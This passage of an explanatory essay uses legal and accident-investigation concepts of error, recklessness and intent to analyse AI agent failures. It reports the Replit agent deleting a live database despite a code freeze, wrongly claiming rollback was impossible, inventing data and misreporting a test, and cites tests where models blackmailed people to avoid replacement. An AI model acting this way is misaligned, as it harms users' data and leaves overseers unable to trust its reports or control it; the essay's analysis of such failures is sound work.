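# How accident investigators and courts tell error from intent, and what that offers for explaining AI failures

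## Error, intent and the questions between them

When an aircraft crashes, a building burns or a company's accounts turn out to be false, somebody has to decide whether the people involved made an error, took a risk they should not have taken, or meant the harm. Air-crash investigators, courts, fraud examiners and network engineers all make this judgment, and each profession has its own definitions and ways of gathering evidence. AI models now write software, run commands on live computer systems and delete files with little supervision. When one of them does damage, its developers and users want to know whether it misunderstood the task or was pursuing something nobody had asked for. The older professions' methods may help, but they were developed for judging people, and how far they apply to AI is an open question.

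### The Replit database deletion

A case from July 2025 shows the difficulty. Replit runs a website where people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language. The programming is done by an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor or a database. Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent more than a week building an application on Replit while posting about it on X. He had declared a code freeze, a period during which nobody may change anything, but on about the ninth day, by SaaStr's account, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

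The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. Replit has a rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, but the agent said that it did not work for databases and that every version was gone. Lemkin tried it anyway and it worked, as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reported from his posts of 19 July. The next day Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production, or live, database and called this unacceptable. He also promised Lemkin a refund and, as NDTV reported, a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened".

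Those facts are fairly solid. The explanation is much weaker, because nearly all of it comes from text the agent produced afterwards, when Lemkin questioned it. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one of his questions: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed and listed its offences point by point. When Lemkin asked for a score, it rated the damage at 95 out of 100. The reason it gave was that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

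The agent's messages are inconsistent, at least as quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. In one, the agent observes that the database "appears empty" and infers that something had cleared it since Lemkin last logged in. In another, it admits to running a command without permission because the database already looked empty. It adds that the command had seemed safe because Drizzle, a tool that updates a database's structure to match the code, had detected no changes. But if the data was already gone when the agent ran that command, the command did not delete it. The agent may have deleted the data earlier with another command, which would fit Masad's statement, or the messages may have the order of events wrong. An outsider cannot tell which, because Lemkin published neither his exact prompts nor the whole sequence of events, as The Stack noted at the time.

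Even the agent's instructions are somewhat unclear. SaaStr described eleven warnings in capital letters against changing code during the freeze. The Register also quoted Lemkin on eleven warnings in capitals, but alongside a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. If the agent's messages are accurate, a project file they quote did contain a written ban on further changes.

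Replit attributed the agent's false statement about recovery to "hallucination", according to SFist (2025), meaning that the model produced a fluent claim without any basis. Masad said that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents, as TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reported. Lemkin thought that it had either made up the answer or not known about the options, according to Fortune (2025). He raised both possibilities in his posts, asking why Replit had "lied" and, in the next sentence, why it did not know how its own feature worked. Someone who repeats a false statement he believes is not lying. The missing documents would explain why the agent did not know the answer, but they do less to explain why it sounded certain, since it could have said that it did not know.

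### Four questions inside one word

Press coverage described an agent that had "gone rogue" and tried to cover its tracks, which comes close to calling the whole affair deliberate. That word runs several questions together. Suppose a caretaker locks a storeroom at night with a colleague inside. He turned the key deliberately, in the sense that his hand did not slip. Whether he deliberately trapped his colleague is another matter, and to settle it one would have to ask:

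- Who or what performed the act? It may have been the caretaker, or a timer on the lock.
- Did the actor understand it? The caretaker may not have known that anyone was inside.
- Did the actor want the result? He may have known, and locked up anyway because he wanted to go home.
- Why? He may have wanted her shut in as a joke, or out of spite, or to keep her from a meeting.

Purpose and motive are easy to confuse. A caretaker who locks the door to trap his colleague has that purpose whether he does it as a joke or out of spite. The joke or the spite is his motive, and an investigator can be sure of the purpose without knowing the motive.

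With software, it can be hard even to tell who acted. In March 2026 Amazon held a meeting after a series of outages on its website and app. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that it was caused by a user error that the company's systems had allowed to spread too far. The two descriptions need not conflict, because when an engineer approves a faulty change drafted by an AI tool, the failure can be attributed to either the tool or the engineer.

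Replit confirmed that its agent deleted the data. But the agent could do so only because people had put test and live data in a single database and given the agent write access to it. Lemkin's side did not know the database was shared; SaaStr wrote that the possibility had never occurred to them. If the project's owner could believe that development work left the live data alone, the agent may well have acted on the same false belief.

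Nothing in the reporting suggests that the agent wanted the data to be lost or that the loss served any purpose. Whether it meant to break the freeze is a separate question, because it apparently had the ban on file and ran commands anyway. The only explanation offered is panic, which comes from the agent's own later text.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

In *Human Error* (1990), James Reason, a British psychologist who studied industrial and transport accidents, classified unsafe acts by what the person had intended. Unsafe acts are errors and breaches of rules that people commit where there is a hazard. Safety specialists still use his classification widely.

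In a slip, the plan is fine but attention fails and the person does something else, as when a man making breakfast pours orange juice on his cereal. A lapse is a failure of memory, and often the only visible sign is a missing action, as when someone puts a pan on the stove, answers the telephone and forgets the pan. In a mistake, the person carries out the plan correctly but the plan is bad. For example, a driver takes the bridge road to save time, unaware that the bridge closed last month. A violation is a departure from a rule the person knows about, such as driving at fifty in a thirty zone because one is late.

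Slips, lapses and mistakes are all errors. An error is an act or omission that did not go as the person meant, or that went as meant but rested on a false belief. A violation is not an error, and it does not fit the everyday contrast between accident and intent, because the person breaks a rule on purpose without meaning to cause harm. A speeding driver, for example, intends to speed but not to hit anyone. Reason classed sabotage separately, because the saboteur breaks the rule and also wants the damage. Much of the argument in courts and crash inquiries is about whether the evidence shows that someone intended only the act or also the harm.

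One act can also fall into two classes. The driver may speed (a violation) because she wrongly believes that the road is empty (a mistake). If the agent's messages were accurate, its behaviour at Replit would also be both, because it broke a freeze that it had on file while wrongly believing that the command was harmless.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (September 2026) reports a clearer case. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes while clearing out a test copy of a developer's project. About 7,300 of those files were due for removal. The other 48,218 were the developer's working files, which he had told the agent to leave alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to folders elsewhere on the machine. The agent did not recognise them as pointers, so it deleted the files in the folders they pointed to. Ten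 earlier jobs in the same series had gone without trouble. In its first message afterwards, the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something.

That is a mistake in Reason's sense, since the clean-up went as planned but the plan rested on a false belief about the folders. The story comes from the developer's own post, which has since disappeared, so it deserves some caution. Still, the explanation has an advantage over the Replit one, because the pointers account for why the clean-up removed the working files along with the test copy, and an engineer can check how such pointers behave without asking the agent about its state of mind.

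### What each inquiry is for

A safety investigation, a civil court and a criminal court may all examine the same crash for different purposes. The safety investigation aims to prevent future accidents, and safety boards' rules steer them away from assigning blame. A civil court decides whether one party must compensate another for a loss, so it mostly considers whether somebody failed to take the care they owed and whether that failure caused the loss. A criminal court decides whether the state may punish a person. It requires the most certainty of the three and usually examines the accused's state of mind most closely, because the law grades fault from carelessness up to purpose and punishes accordingly.

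Replit's fix was the kind a safety investigator would recommend. Masad's team began separating development databases from live ones, which protects customers whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or disregarded them. It would protect them less well against an agent that intended to destroy the data, because such an agent could look for another way to do it. Asking about intent is therefore useful even for a machine that no court can punish, because the right fix may depend on the answer.

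### Agents, training and written reasoning

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Other software turns some of the model's text into commands, carries them out and feeds the results back to the model as more text, repeating this until the task ends. Replit's agent ran on two language models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack.

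Training gives the model its behaviour. Computers adjust billions of numbers inside the model, first so that it gets better at predicting a huge body of existing text, and then so that its answers and actions score better with human raters or automatic checks. Engineers choose the text and the scoring but do not write the behaviour rule by rule, so nobody can look up the line of code that made the model delete a database. The scoring may also reward something slightly different from what the engineers intended. If a coding model's score depends on passing tests, any way of passing them raises the score, including ways that leave the software broken.

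Many models also write out their reasoning, called chain of thought, before they answer or act. Investigators can learn from it because it dates from before the act, although nothing guarantees that it records what actually drove the act. Lemkin's published exchanges with the agent are weaker evidence, since the agent wrote its messages after the event, in reply to accusations. The software developer Sean Goedecke argues in *Do not yell at the language model* that such accusations shape what the model writes next. In his account, a model continues the conversation it is given and its own earlier messages strongly influence its later ones, so a model that has just admitted a blunder tends to continue in the character of someone who blunders. Goedecke was giving practical advice (correct the error calmly and move on), and he supports it with an argument, not an experiment. If he is right, though,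 the confession loses much of its value as evidence, because the conversation had already put the agent in the role of a guilty junior employee, who would write "I panicked".

Misaligned intent would be an AI system's pursuit of an outcome that its developers and users did not want, rather than a failure of ability or understanding. TechTarget's article on the Replit case quotes a June 2025 Anthropic report on tests in which models blackmailed officials and leaked information to competitors when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Blackmail takes several steps that make sense only together, as a means to an end, and the Replit deletion has no such structure.

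The more suspicious conduct came shortly before it. By Lemkin's account, the agent had spent a day covering up bugs with invented data and reports, and had misreported the result of a unit test, an automatic check on one piece of code. Invented data makes unfinished work look finished, and the model might have learned to produce it if its training had rewarded the appearance of success. Or the model may have filled a gap with plausible text, as it seems to have done when Lemkin asked about the rollback. The screenshots can't distinguish between these explanations.

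## Degrees of fault in law, from carelessness to purpose

Criminal lawyers need finer distinctions than "on purpose" and "by accident". They call the state of mind that a crime requires, in addition to the act, mens rea. The best-known American scheme for classifying it is in the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published in 1962 for state legislatures to copy or adapt. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), the Code has influenced American criminal law most through its provisions on fault, above all section 2.02. That section defines four states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

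### One valve, four states of mind

Suppose a worker at a chemical plant shuts a valve on an air line, and a cleaner breathing from that line inside a storage tank suffocates. The worker could fall under any of the four definitions of fault, whose exact wording is in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, an online copy of the main provisions.

He acts purposely if killing the cleaner is his "conscious object", even if he is unlikely to succeed. He may think she will probably notice and climb out, but if he shuts the valve hoping that she won't, her death is still his purpose. The same is true in English law. In an example from Oxford University Press teaching guidance, a man puts peanut oil on his enemy's toothbrush, hoping to kill her and believing that she may be allergic. He intends her death even though he thinks the plan is unlikely to work.

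He acts knowingly if he wants something else but is aware that her death is "practically certain" to follow. Suppose the air is leaking into an expensive batch of product and spoiling it. He shuts the valve to save the batch, knowing that she is at the bottom of the tank and cannot get out in time. If she somehow survived, he would be relieved and his plan would still have worked, whereas the worker who wanted her dead would have failed.

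He acts recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". For example, he knows that cleaners are often in the tank on Thursdays and thinks of checking, but shuts the valve without looking because his shift ends in five minutes. The same risk might be justifiable if the air were feeding a fire that threatened everyone in the building. Ignoring the risk must also be a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do.

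He acts negligently if he should be aware of such a risk and is not. A tag on the valve warns that somebody is in the tank, but he is distracted and doesn't read it. The Code again requires a gross deviation, here from the care a reasonable person would take, so a moment's ordinary inattention may not be enough. If a colleague had hung the tag on the wrong valve, the worker might not be at fault at all.

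He turns the handle deliberately in every version. The Code applies the four states of mind separately to the conduct, the surrounding circumstances and the result, so a person can be purposeful about his conduct but only negligent about its result. If he fell against the valve during a seizure, there would be no voluntary act, and the four grades would not apply. None of the definitions includes motive, so the purposeful worker's reason for wanting the cleaner dead does not affect his grade.

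Proof of a more culpable state of mind always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so a defendant charged with a reckless offence cannot escape conviction by showing that he acted on purpose. Where a statute specifies no state of mind, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness, so negligence is enough for a crime only where the legislature has said so.

### Results foreseen but not wanted

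English law has no separate grade of knowledge for killings. Murder requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury, so a court trying the worker who saved the batch would have to decide whether he intended a death that he foresaw but did not want. Lawyers call this kind of intent oblique intent, and for decades judges disagreed about how sure of the result the person had to be.

The House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998) recounts earlier disagreement over how much foresight was enough for murder. In *Hyam* (1974), a woman had burned down the house of her rival in love and killed the children inside. Three of the five judges upheld her murder conviction, but each set a different threshold: foresight of a high probability, of a probability, or of a serious risk. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech in *Woollin*, described the law after *Hyam* as in disarray.

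Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge first told the jury to consider whether Woollin had foreseen serious injury as virtually certain, a test the Court of Appeal had set out in Nedrick (1986). The next day he spoke of a "substantial risk" instead, and the jury convicted Woollin of murder. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter because the judge's phrase had blurred the line between intention and recklessness.

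Steyn said the effect of the Nedrick test is that a result someone foresees as virtually certain is an intended result. But he also left the decision to the jury, on all the evidence, and preferred to tell jurors that they may "find" intention. So foreseeing a virtual certainty arguably permits a finding of intention without requiring one. Steyn accepted the awkward consequence that a terrorist whose bomb kills the officer sent to defuse it might escape a murder conviction, because he may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. Manslaughter can also carry a life sentence, however.

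Air law has its own term, wilful misconduct. The Warsaw Convention, a 1929 treaty on international flights, caps what an airline owes for a passenger's death, but the cap does not apply if the airline's staff caused the damage by wilful misconduct. The usual definition comes from *Horabin v British Overseas Airways Corporation* (1952), which the Singapore High Court quoted in *Clarke Beryl Claire v SilkAir (Singapore) Pte Ltd* (2001), a case about the loss of a SilkAir jet. In *Horabin*, Mr Justice Barry called wilful misconduct "misconduct to which the will is a party" and held that it differs in kind from carelessness, however gross. The person must either know that he is doing wrong and do it anyway, or act without caring whether it is right or wrong and regardless of the safety of the aircraft.

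Under that wording, a person need not want or even expect a crash. A pilot who skips a required check because he is late, knowing that this is wrong but confident that he will land safely, has committed a violation in Reason's classification and probably wilful misconduct under Barry's definition. A pilot who forgets the check has had a lapse, and the cap on liability still applies.

A 1955 amendment made the test harder for passengers' families, who must now prove intent to cause damage, or recklessness "with knowledge that damage would probably result". Singapore's Court of Appeal has held that the person who acted must actually have had this knowledge, and that recklessness alone is not enough. The confident pilot's airline would therefore now keep the cap on its liability, because he thought he would land safely.

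### The nurse and the wrong drug

The difference between recklessness and negligence depends on whether the person took in a warning, which was the central dispute in a Tennessee homicide trial in 2022. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, had to fetch the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient due for a scan. She instead took vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, from a computerised medicine cabinet. She injected Murphey and left her to be scanned, and Murphey was brain-dead by the time anybody discovered the error.

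Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. Tennessee's definitions of recklessness and criminal negligence closely follow the Model Penal Code. Under FindLaw's *Tennessee Code Title 39. Criminal Offenses § 39-11-302* (2024), a reckless person "is aware of but consciously disregards" the risk, while a criminally negligent one "ought to be aware" of it.

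An investigation report found that Vaught had overlooked several warning signs, including that Versed is a liquid and vecuronium is a powder. Her lawyer, Peter Strianse, replied that she could not have recklessly disregarded warning signs if she honestly believed she had the right drug (KFF Health News, *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error*, 2022). Logically he was right, because somebody who sincerely believes she is holding a sedative is not consciously running the risk that it is a paralytic, however many clues she has missed.

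Each further warning makes the failure to notice worse, which points to gross negligence. It also makes it less likely that none of the warnings registered, which points to recklessness. Vaught told the state nursing board that she had become "complacent" and "distracted" and had not double-checked the drug despite several opportunities, which fits inattention.

The prosecutor, Chad Jackson, compared Vaught to a drunk driver and said she was worse, as if she had been driving with her eyes closed. The comparison suggests a different route to recklessness. A drunk driver may not see the pedestrian, but he knowingly took a risk when he set off. If Vaught knew she was skipping a check, and knew what the check was for, she might have consciously run a general risk of giving the wrong drug even while believing that this particular vial was the right one. But Jackson also told the jury that she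 "could not bother to pay attention", which is a fair description of negligence.

The jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser included offense, and of gross neglect. Juries do not give reasons, so it is unclear whether the jurors accepted Strianse's argument or doubted the proof. KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error* reports that the judge granted her three years of probation, after which the court would expunge the conviction.

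Negligence was open to argument too, since it depends on what a reasonable nurse would have done. The defence claimed that Vaught had not acted outside the norm and that problems at the hospital were partly to blame (CBS News, 2022). A hospital official testified that the technical problems with the cabinets had ended weeks earlier. Vaught had admitted her error, and prosecutors played a recording of her admission in court. The American Nurses Association objected to the verdict because it feared that other nurses would stop reporting their errors.

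### How well people tell the grades apart

Jurors in trials like this must sort a stranger's state of mind into categories that legal scholars devised. In *Sorting Guilty Minds*, Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) tested whether ordinary people can do it. They suspected that people would have trouble telling knowledge from recklessness, and they point out that the difference is a matter of degree. Someone who fires over a man's head at a bird and hits the man has been reckless, while someone who fires through the man to hit the bird has killed knowingly. Both consciously took a risk, but in the second case the risk was close to 100%.

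The group wrote 30 stories about a man called John who causes harm, from spilt coffee to death. In one, he drops wooden planks on a bicycle trail and two cyclists crash. Each three-sentence story had five versions, one for each of the Code's states of mind and one in which John is blameless, and only the middle sentence changed between them. Nine professors of criminal law sorted the 150 scenarios into the intended categories 84% of the time, so the wording was reasonably clear to experts.

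In all, 1,326 Americans took part in the experiments online, each reading one version of each of 30 stories. In the first experiment, 196 people who were given no legal definitions rated how much punishment John deserved, from 0 to 9. They gave the highest ratings for purposeful harm, lower ones for negligent harm and the lowest for blameless harm, as the Code assumes. But their ratings for knowing and reckless harm were similar. The difference was statistically significant in only six of the 30 stories, and in one of those, people thought the reckless John deserved more punishment.

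Definitions did not help people tell the two grades apart, whether they read them once at the start (96 people) or had them on screen throughout (97 people). The researchers then gave 201 people the definitions and asked them to name John's state of mind. Guessing would have been right about 20% of the time in each row.

| John's state of mind | Example of the wording used | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
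| Purposeful | "decides to" | 78% |
| Knowing | "practically certain that" | 50% |
| Reckless | "aware there is a substantial risk" | 40% |
| Negligent | "wasn't paying attention" | 48% |
| Blameless | "through an honest mistake" | 88% |

A last group of 150 people practised sorting scenarios before rating punishment. Even those who sorted at least 75% of them correctly did not punish knowing harm significantly more than reckless harm. So confusion over the categories explains part of the result, but some people who could tell the two apart apparently did not think the difference deserved much extra punishment. Shen and colleagues suggested better jury instructions, new definitions, or dropping the distinction, perhaps only for homicide, where it can greatly change the sentence.

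The participants answered alone, whereas jurors deliberate, and discussion might correct some mistakes. But the participants' task was much easier than a juror's, because the scenarios told them what John was thinking, while jurors have to infer it from what the defendant did and said. If half of the readers misclassify a man described as practically certain of the harm, jurors who must first work out how certain the defendant was are unlikely to be precise.

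### Wilful blindness

The experiments covered only knowledge of results. Many crimes instead require knowledge of a fact, such as what is in a suitcase, so people might try to avoid liability by not finding out. The doctrine of wilful blindness addresses people who strongly suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it. English courts developed it in the nineteenth century, and American courts soon followed.

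The modern American case on deliberate ignorance is United States v. Jewell (1976). Jewell drove into the United States in a car with marijuana in a hidden compartment and said he had not known it was there. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction, reasoning that people who know enough to blind themselves to direct proof of a fact in effect know it. Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on that court, dissented.

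The Supreme Court defined the doctrine in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011). SEB, a French company, held an American patent on a deep fryer with a cool outer surface. Pentalpha, a manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong, copied everything except its cosmetic features and sold the copies to American retailers. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent, and the Court held that inducement requires knowing that the induced acts infringe. Pentalpha said it had not known of the patent until it heard about a lawsuit in 1998.

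The lower court had thought it enough that Pentalpha "deliberately disregarded a known risk" of a patent. The Supreme Court rejected that test as too loose and set out two requirements for wilful blindness:

1. The defendant must subjectively believe that there is a high probability that the fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

Pentalpha still lost, by eight votes to one. Its president held American patents and knew that goods made for overseas markets usually carry no American patent markings, yet the company had copied an overseas model. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the fryer was a copy. The majority could think of no reason for withholding this except to set up a claim of plausible deniability.

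Recklessness requires less than wilful blindness on both counts. The reckless person knows of a substantial risk, which may be well below a high probability, and he need not do anything to stay ignorant. At the chemical plant, a worker who suspects that somebody may be in the tank and doesn't bother to look is reckless. He is wilfully blind if he is nearly sure that somebody is in there and goes round by the yard to avoid seeing a board in the corridor that lists everyone inside.

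Under section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, by contrast, awareness of a high probability that a fact exists is enough to establish knowledge of it, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". The person need not have avoided learning the truth. The exception protects someone who sees a high risk that the fact exists but sincerely concludes that it does not. The Supreme Court's two requirements contain no such exception, and Kennedy, by then a justice and the only dissenter, objected that a person can meet them while believing that he is not infringing.

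### Whether it is as bad as knowing

The usual justification for treating wilful blindness as knowledge has three steps. A wilfully blind person lacks knowledge in the ordinary sense. He is still as blameworthy as someone who knows, a claim that philosophers of law call the equal culpability thesis. And where a statute uses the word "knowingly", a court may convict a person who is as blameworthy as someone who knows.

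Jewell avoids the first step by holding that the willfully blind person does, in effect, know. Kennedy made a narrower version of this argument in Global-Tech. He argued that knowledge doesn't require certainty and that avoiding proof is often good evidence that a person already knew, so a jury could find that Pentalpha actually knew without any special doctrine. That would work for many defendants, but not for one who succeeded in staying ignorant, which is the case courts developed the doctrine to handle.

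Most of the philosophical dispute is about the second step. Kennedy asked whether a lawyer who avoids learning that his client will lie on the stand is as guilty as one who knowingly presents the lie. Husak and Callender, in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, a 1994 article that he cited, make motive decisive, so the person must stay ignorant in order to avoid blame or liability. Deborah Hellman replied in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) that a motive test cannot separate the drug courier who doesn't look in the suitcase from the defence lawyer who doesn't ask, since both may be keeping themselves out of trouble. She thinks that the lawyer is justified, and that wilful blindness is culpable when the decision to stay blind is unjustified. Her account gives the right answer about lawyers, but it leaves open why unjustified blindness should be as bad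 as knowing.

In *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014), Alexander Sarch rejects both the broad thesis that many courts have adopted and the narrower versions of Husak and Hellman. He starts from a duty to make reasonable inquiries. The wilfully blind person is already reckless, since she goes ahead despite her suspicion, and she is also to blame for not finding out. If that second fault is serious enough, she is as culpable, other things equal, as someone who acts with knowledge, as Webster summarises the argument in *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*. A courier who doesn't open the bag because its owners would shoot him has probably not breached the duty, so his ignorance would not count as knowledge.

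If blame adds up in this way, deliberate avoidance is only one way to reach the total. Sarch accepts this in *Beyond Willful Ignorance* and argues that some reckless ignorance should also substitute for knowledge, partly because lawyers and accountants have an incentive not to notice their clients' fraud. Courts may not welcome this extension, because it would make the doctrine considerably wider and the Supreme Court had praised the doctrine's two requirements for keeping it narrow.

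Even if the blame is equal, the third step still needs a reason why a court may act on it when the statute says "knowingly". Husak and Callender treat this as a problem for the principle of legality, which forbids punishment without a law that covers the case. Kennedy wrote that "judges should not broaden a legislative proscription by analogy." The majority relied on the doctrine's long history and wide acceptance by federal judges, but a settled practice may still have been wrong from the start. The objection is much weaker in a state whose legislature has enacted a provision like section 2.02(7), because the lawmakers themselves have said what counts as knowledge.

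All sides in this argument are discussing knowledge, and none claims that wilful blindness amounts to purpose. The wilfully blind person wants to remain ignorant, but he may be indifferent to the harm or even sorry about it. Pentalpha wanted to sell fryers and would presumably have been just as happy if no patent had existed. Under the Code, proof of purpose satisfies a requirement of knowledge, but not the reverse. A court could treat the worker who avoided the board as knowing that the cleaner was in the tank, but to convict him of killing her purposely, the prosecution would still have to prove that he shut the valve because he wanted her dead.

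## How much proof a finding of intent needs

To convict the worker at the chemical plant of killing the cleaner purposely, a jury would have to be sure that he wanted her dead. A judge hearing her family's claim for damages would only have to think it more likely than not. A safety investigator might recommend a lock on the valve without deciding whether he did. All three could have the same evidence, but they need different amounts of proof of intent before acting on it.

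### What a safety board means by probable cause

Investigators of international air accidents work under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. As the Singapore High Court put it in the SilkAir case, the sole objective of such an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. An investigator may still conclude that a pilot crashed on purpose, because airlines cannot guard against a danger nobody has identified, but this conclusion only explains the crash and carries no punishment.

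The U.S. Congress requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to determine the "probable causes" of accidents, according to the front matter of the board's report *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002). A probable cause here is the cause the board finds most likely, which is unrelated to the probable cause American police need for an arrest. The term sets no minimum for how likely the cause must be.

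A board can also revise its findings. Macarthur Job, an air-crash investigator, testified for the families in the SilkAir case. In cross-examination, he agreed that in two accidents, United Airlines Flight 811 and a crash at Colorado Springs, the NTSB had ended up blaming a cause it had first dismissed as remote or extremely unlikely. Such revisions are useful to an agency whose job is prevention, but they are much more awkward if somebody has already paid damages or gone to prison because of the first finding.

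American law keeps the two functions apart. A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), bars the use of a board report as evidence in a civil suit for damages from the accident. Lawyers for a victim's family can use the investigators' factual reports and call their own experts, but they cannot tell the jury what the board concluded. One reason for the rule is that a manufacturer or an airline would have a stronger incentive to withhold information if the board's report could lose it a lawsuit. The American Nurses Association similarly feared that nurses would stop reporting errors after the Vaught verdict.

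The statute does not bind foreign courts. The Singapore judge considered both the NTSB's view that intentional pilot action could explain the SilkAir crash and the Indonesian investigators' view that the cause was unknown.

### The three legal standards

The lowest standard of proof is the ordinary civil one, called preponderance of the evidence in the US and the balance of probabilities in England. The judge or jury must think the fact more likely than not. The highest, used in criminal trials, is proof beyond reasonable doubt; English judges usually tell jurors that they must be sure. American courts also have a standard in between, clear and convincing evidence, which requires the fact to be highly probable. The US Supreme Court required it in Addington v. Texas (1979) before a state may commit somebody indefinitely to a mental hospital, and many states require it for fraud.

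In one English inquest, the standard of proof determined whether the jury could record a suicide. James Maughan, who had a history of mental illness, died in his prison cell in July 2016. At the time, jurors had to be sure that a death was suicide to record that conclusion, and the coroner ruled that they could not safely be sure. But he let them answer written questions on the balance of probabilities, and they found every element of suicide, including that Maughan had intended to kill himself.

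His brother objected to this. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Maughan) v HM Senior Coroner for Oxfordshire* (2020) removed the inconsistency by applying the civil standard to both kinds of conclusion. Lady Arden, who gave the leading judgment, found no good reason for the higher standard beyond its history, since suicide was a crime until 1961 and inquests were once a route to prosecution. She was also concerned that if coroners record suicide only when they are sure, the figures will be too low and people who try to prevent suicides will miss patterns.

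The court split three to two (Jones, 2020, *Case Comment*). Lord Kerr thought that a graver conclusion may call for a higher standard of proof (12KBW, *R (on the application of Maughan) v Her Majesty's Senior Coroner*). That idea has a long history in English civil courts.

### Whether graver accusations need stronger proof

In Bater v Bater, a divorce case from about 1950 that depended on an allegation of cruelty, Lord Justice Denning said that there are degrees of probability within the civil standard. He thought a court would naturally require a higher degree for fraud than for negligence, which in effect meant that more serious accusations need stronger proof.

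Hornal v Neuberger Products followed in 1956. The buyer of a used lathe alleged that the seller's director had lied about who had reconditioned it. The trial judge believed the buyer on the balance of probabilities but would not have on the criminal standard, so the choice of standard decided the case. The Court of Appeal held that the civil standard applies even when the alleged conduct is a crime. Lord Justice Morris added that judges weighing the probabilities will keep in mind that a person's reputation is at stake. The Singapore judge quoted both Denning and Morris when he decided whether a SilkAir pilot had killed everyone on board. He found the families' case so far short of proof that a lower standard would probably not have helped them.

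These statements conflate two reasons for caution. A false finding of fraud does more damage than a false finding of negligence, and fraud is rarer than negligence. In *Re H* (1996), Lord Nicholls relied mainly on the second, saying that the less likely an event is, the stronger the evidence must be before a court finds that it probably happened.

Lord Hoffmann illustrated the same point with an animal seen walking in Regent's Park in London, an example that NZ Criminal Law (2008) discusses alongside later cases. It takes better evidence to show that the animal was probably a lioness than that it was probably an Alsatian. The standard of proof is the same for both, but lionesses are much less common in parks.

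The House of Lords made the distinction explicit in *In re B (Children)* (2008), after a judge in a child-protection case had been unable to decide whether alleged sexual abuse had happened. Baroness Hale said the standard is the simple balance of probabilities, "neither more nor less", however serious the allegation or its consequences. She added that a serious allegation is not necessarily an improbable one. Returning to the lioness example, she said that an animal seen beside the open lions' enclosure at the zoo may well be a lion.

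Hoffmann agreed, and in his speech in *In re B* he sorted the earlier cases into three kinds. In some, courts had classed proceedings as civil but applied something like the criminal standard because so much was at stake. In others, including Hornal, they had merely observed that improbable events need strong evidence. In the rest, they had confused a higher standard of proof with the need for stronger evidence. He remarked that in Bater the Court of Appeal had ruled that a judge in a cruelty case must not mention the criminal standard but may demand proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is the same standard.

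The two approaches usually lead to the same result, because grave misconduct is usually rare. They differ when the circumstances make it likely. Suppose that £50,000 has gone from a safe and only two employees knew the code. Few employees steal, but if nobody forced the lock, one of these two probably took the money. On the *In re B* approach, the court would now give little weight to the general honesty of employees. On Denning's, it would still want more than a bare probability, because a finding of theft would ruin the person.

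English judges have not entirely dropped the older wording. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *National Bank Trust v Yurov & Ors* (2020) summarises a fraud judgment with the statement that the more serious an allegation is, the less likely it is to be true, a link Hale had denied. The statement is harmless as a rough generalisation, but a judge who applies it mechanically can end up demanding too much proof.

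This happened in a dispute between Bank St Petersburg and Vitaly Arkhangelsky, a Russian businessman who accused the bank of a dishonest conspiracy to seize his companies. Mr Justice Hildyard rejected the accusation, although he admitted to a "nagging and discomfiting feeling" that he might not have heard the whole truth. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial, among other reasons because he had set the standard too high and had not stood back to consider his findings as a whole, as quoted in the High Court's *Bank St Petersburg v Arkhangelsky* (2022). According to Kingsley Napley's *Civil Fraud Quarterly Round-Up* (2020), he had required the facts to be incapable of innocent explanation. Almost any single fact has some innocent explanation, but a civil court has to decide whether innocence is the more likely explanation of all the facts together.

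### Leaving the cause unproved

A court that finds every explanation unlikely should not simply choose the least unlikely one. The leading English authority for this is the House of Lords' decision in *Rhesa Shipping Company S.A. v Edmunds (Popi M)* (1985). The Popi M, a run-down cargo ship built in 1952, was in calm water off Algeria on 5 August 1978 when her crew heard a loud noise and the sea poured into the engine room through a hole in the port side. A tanker picked up the crew, and the ship sank in deep water that evening.

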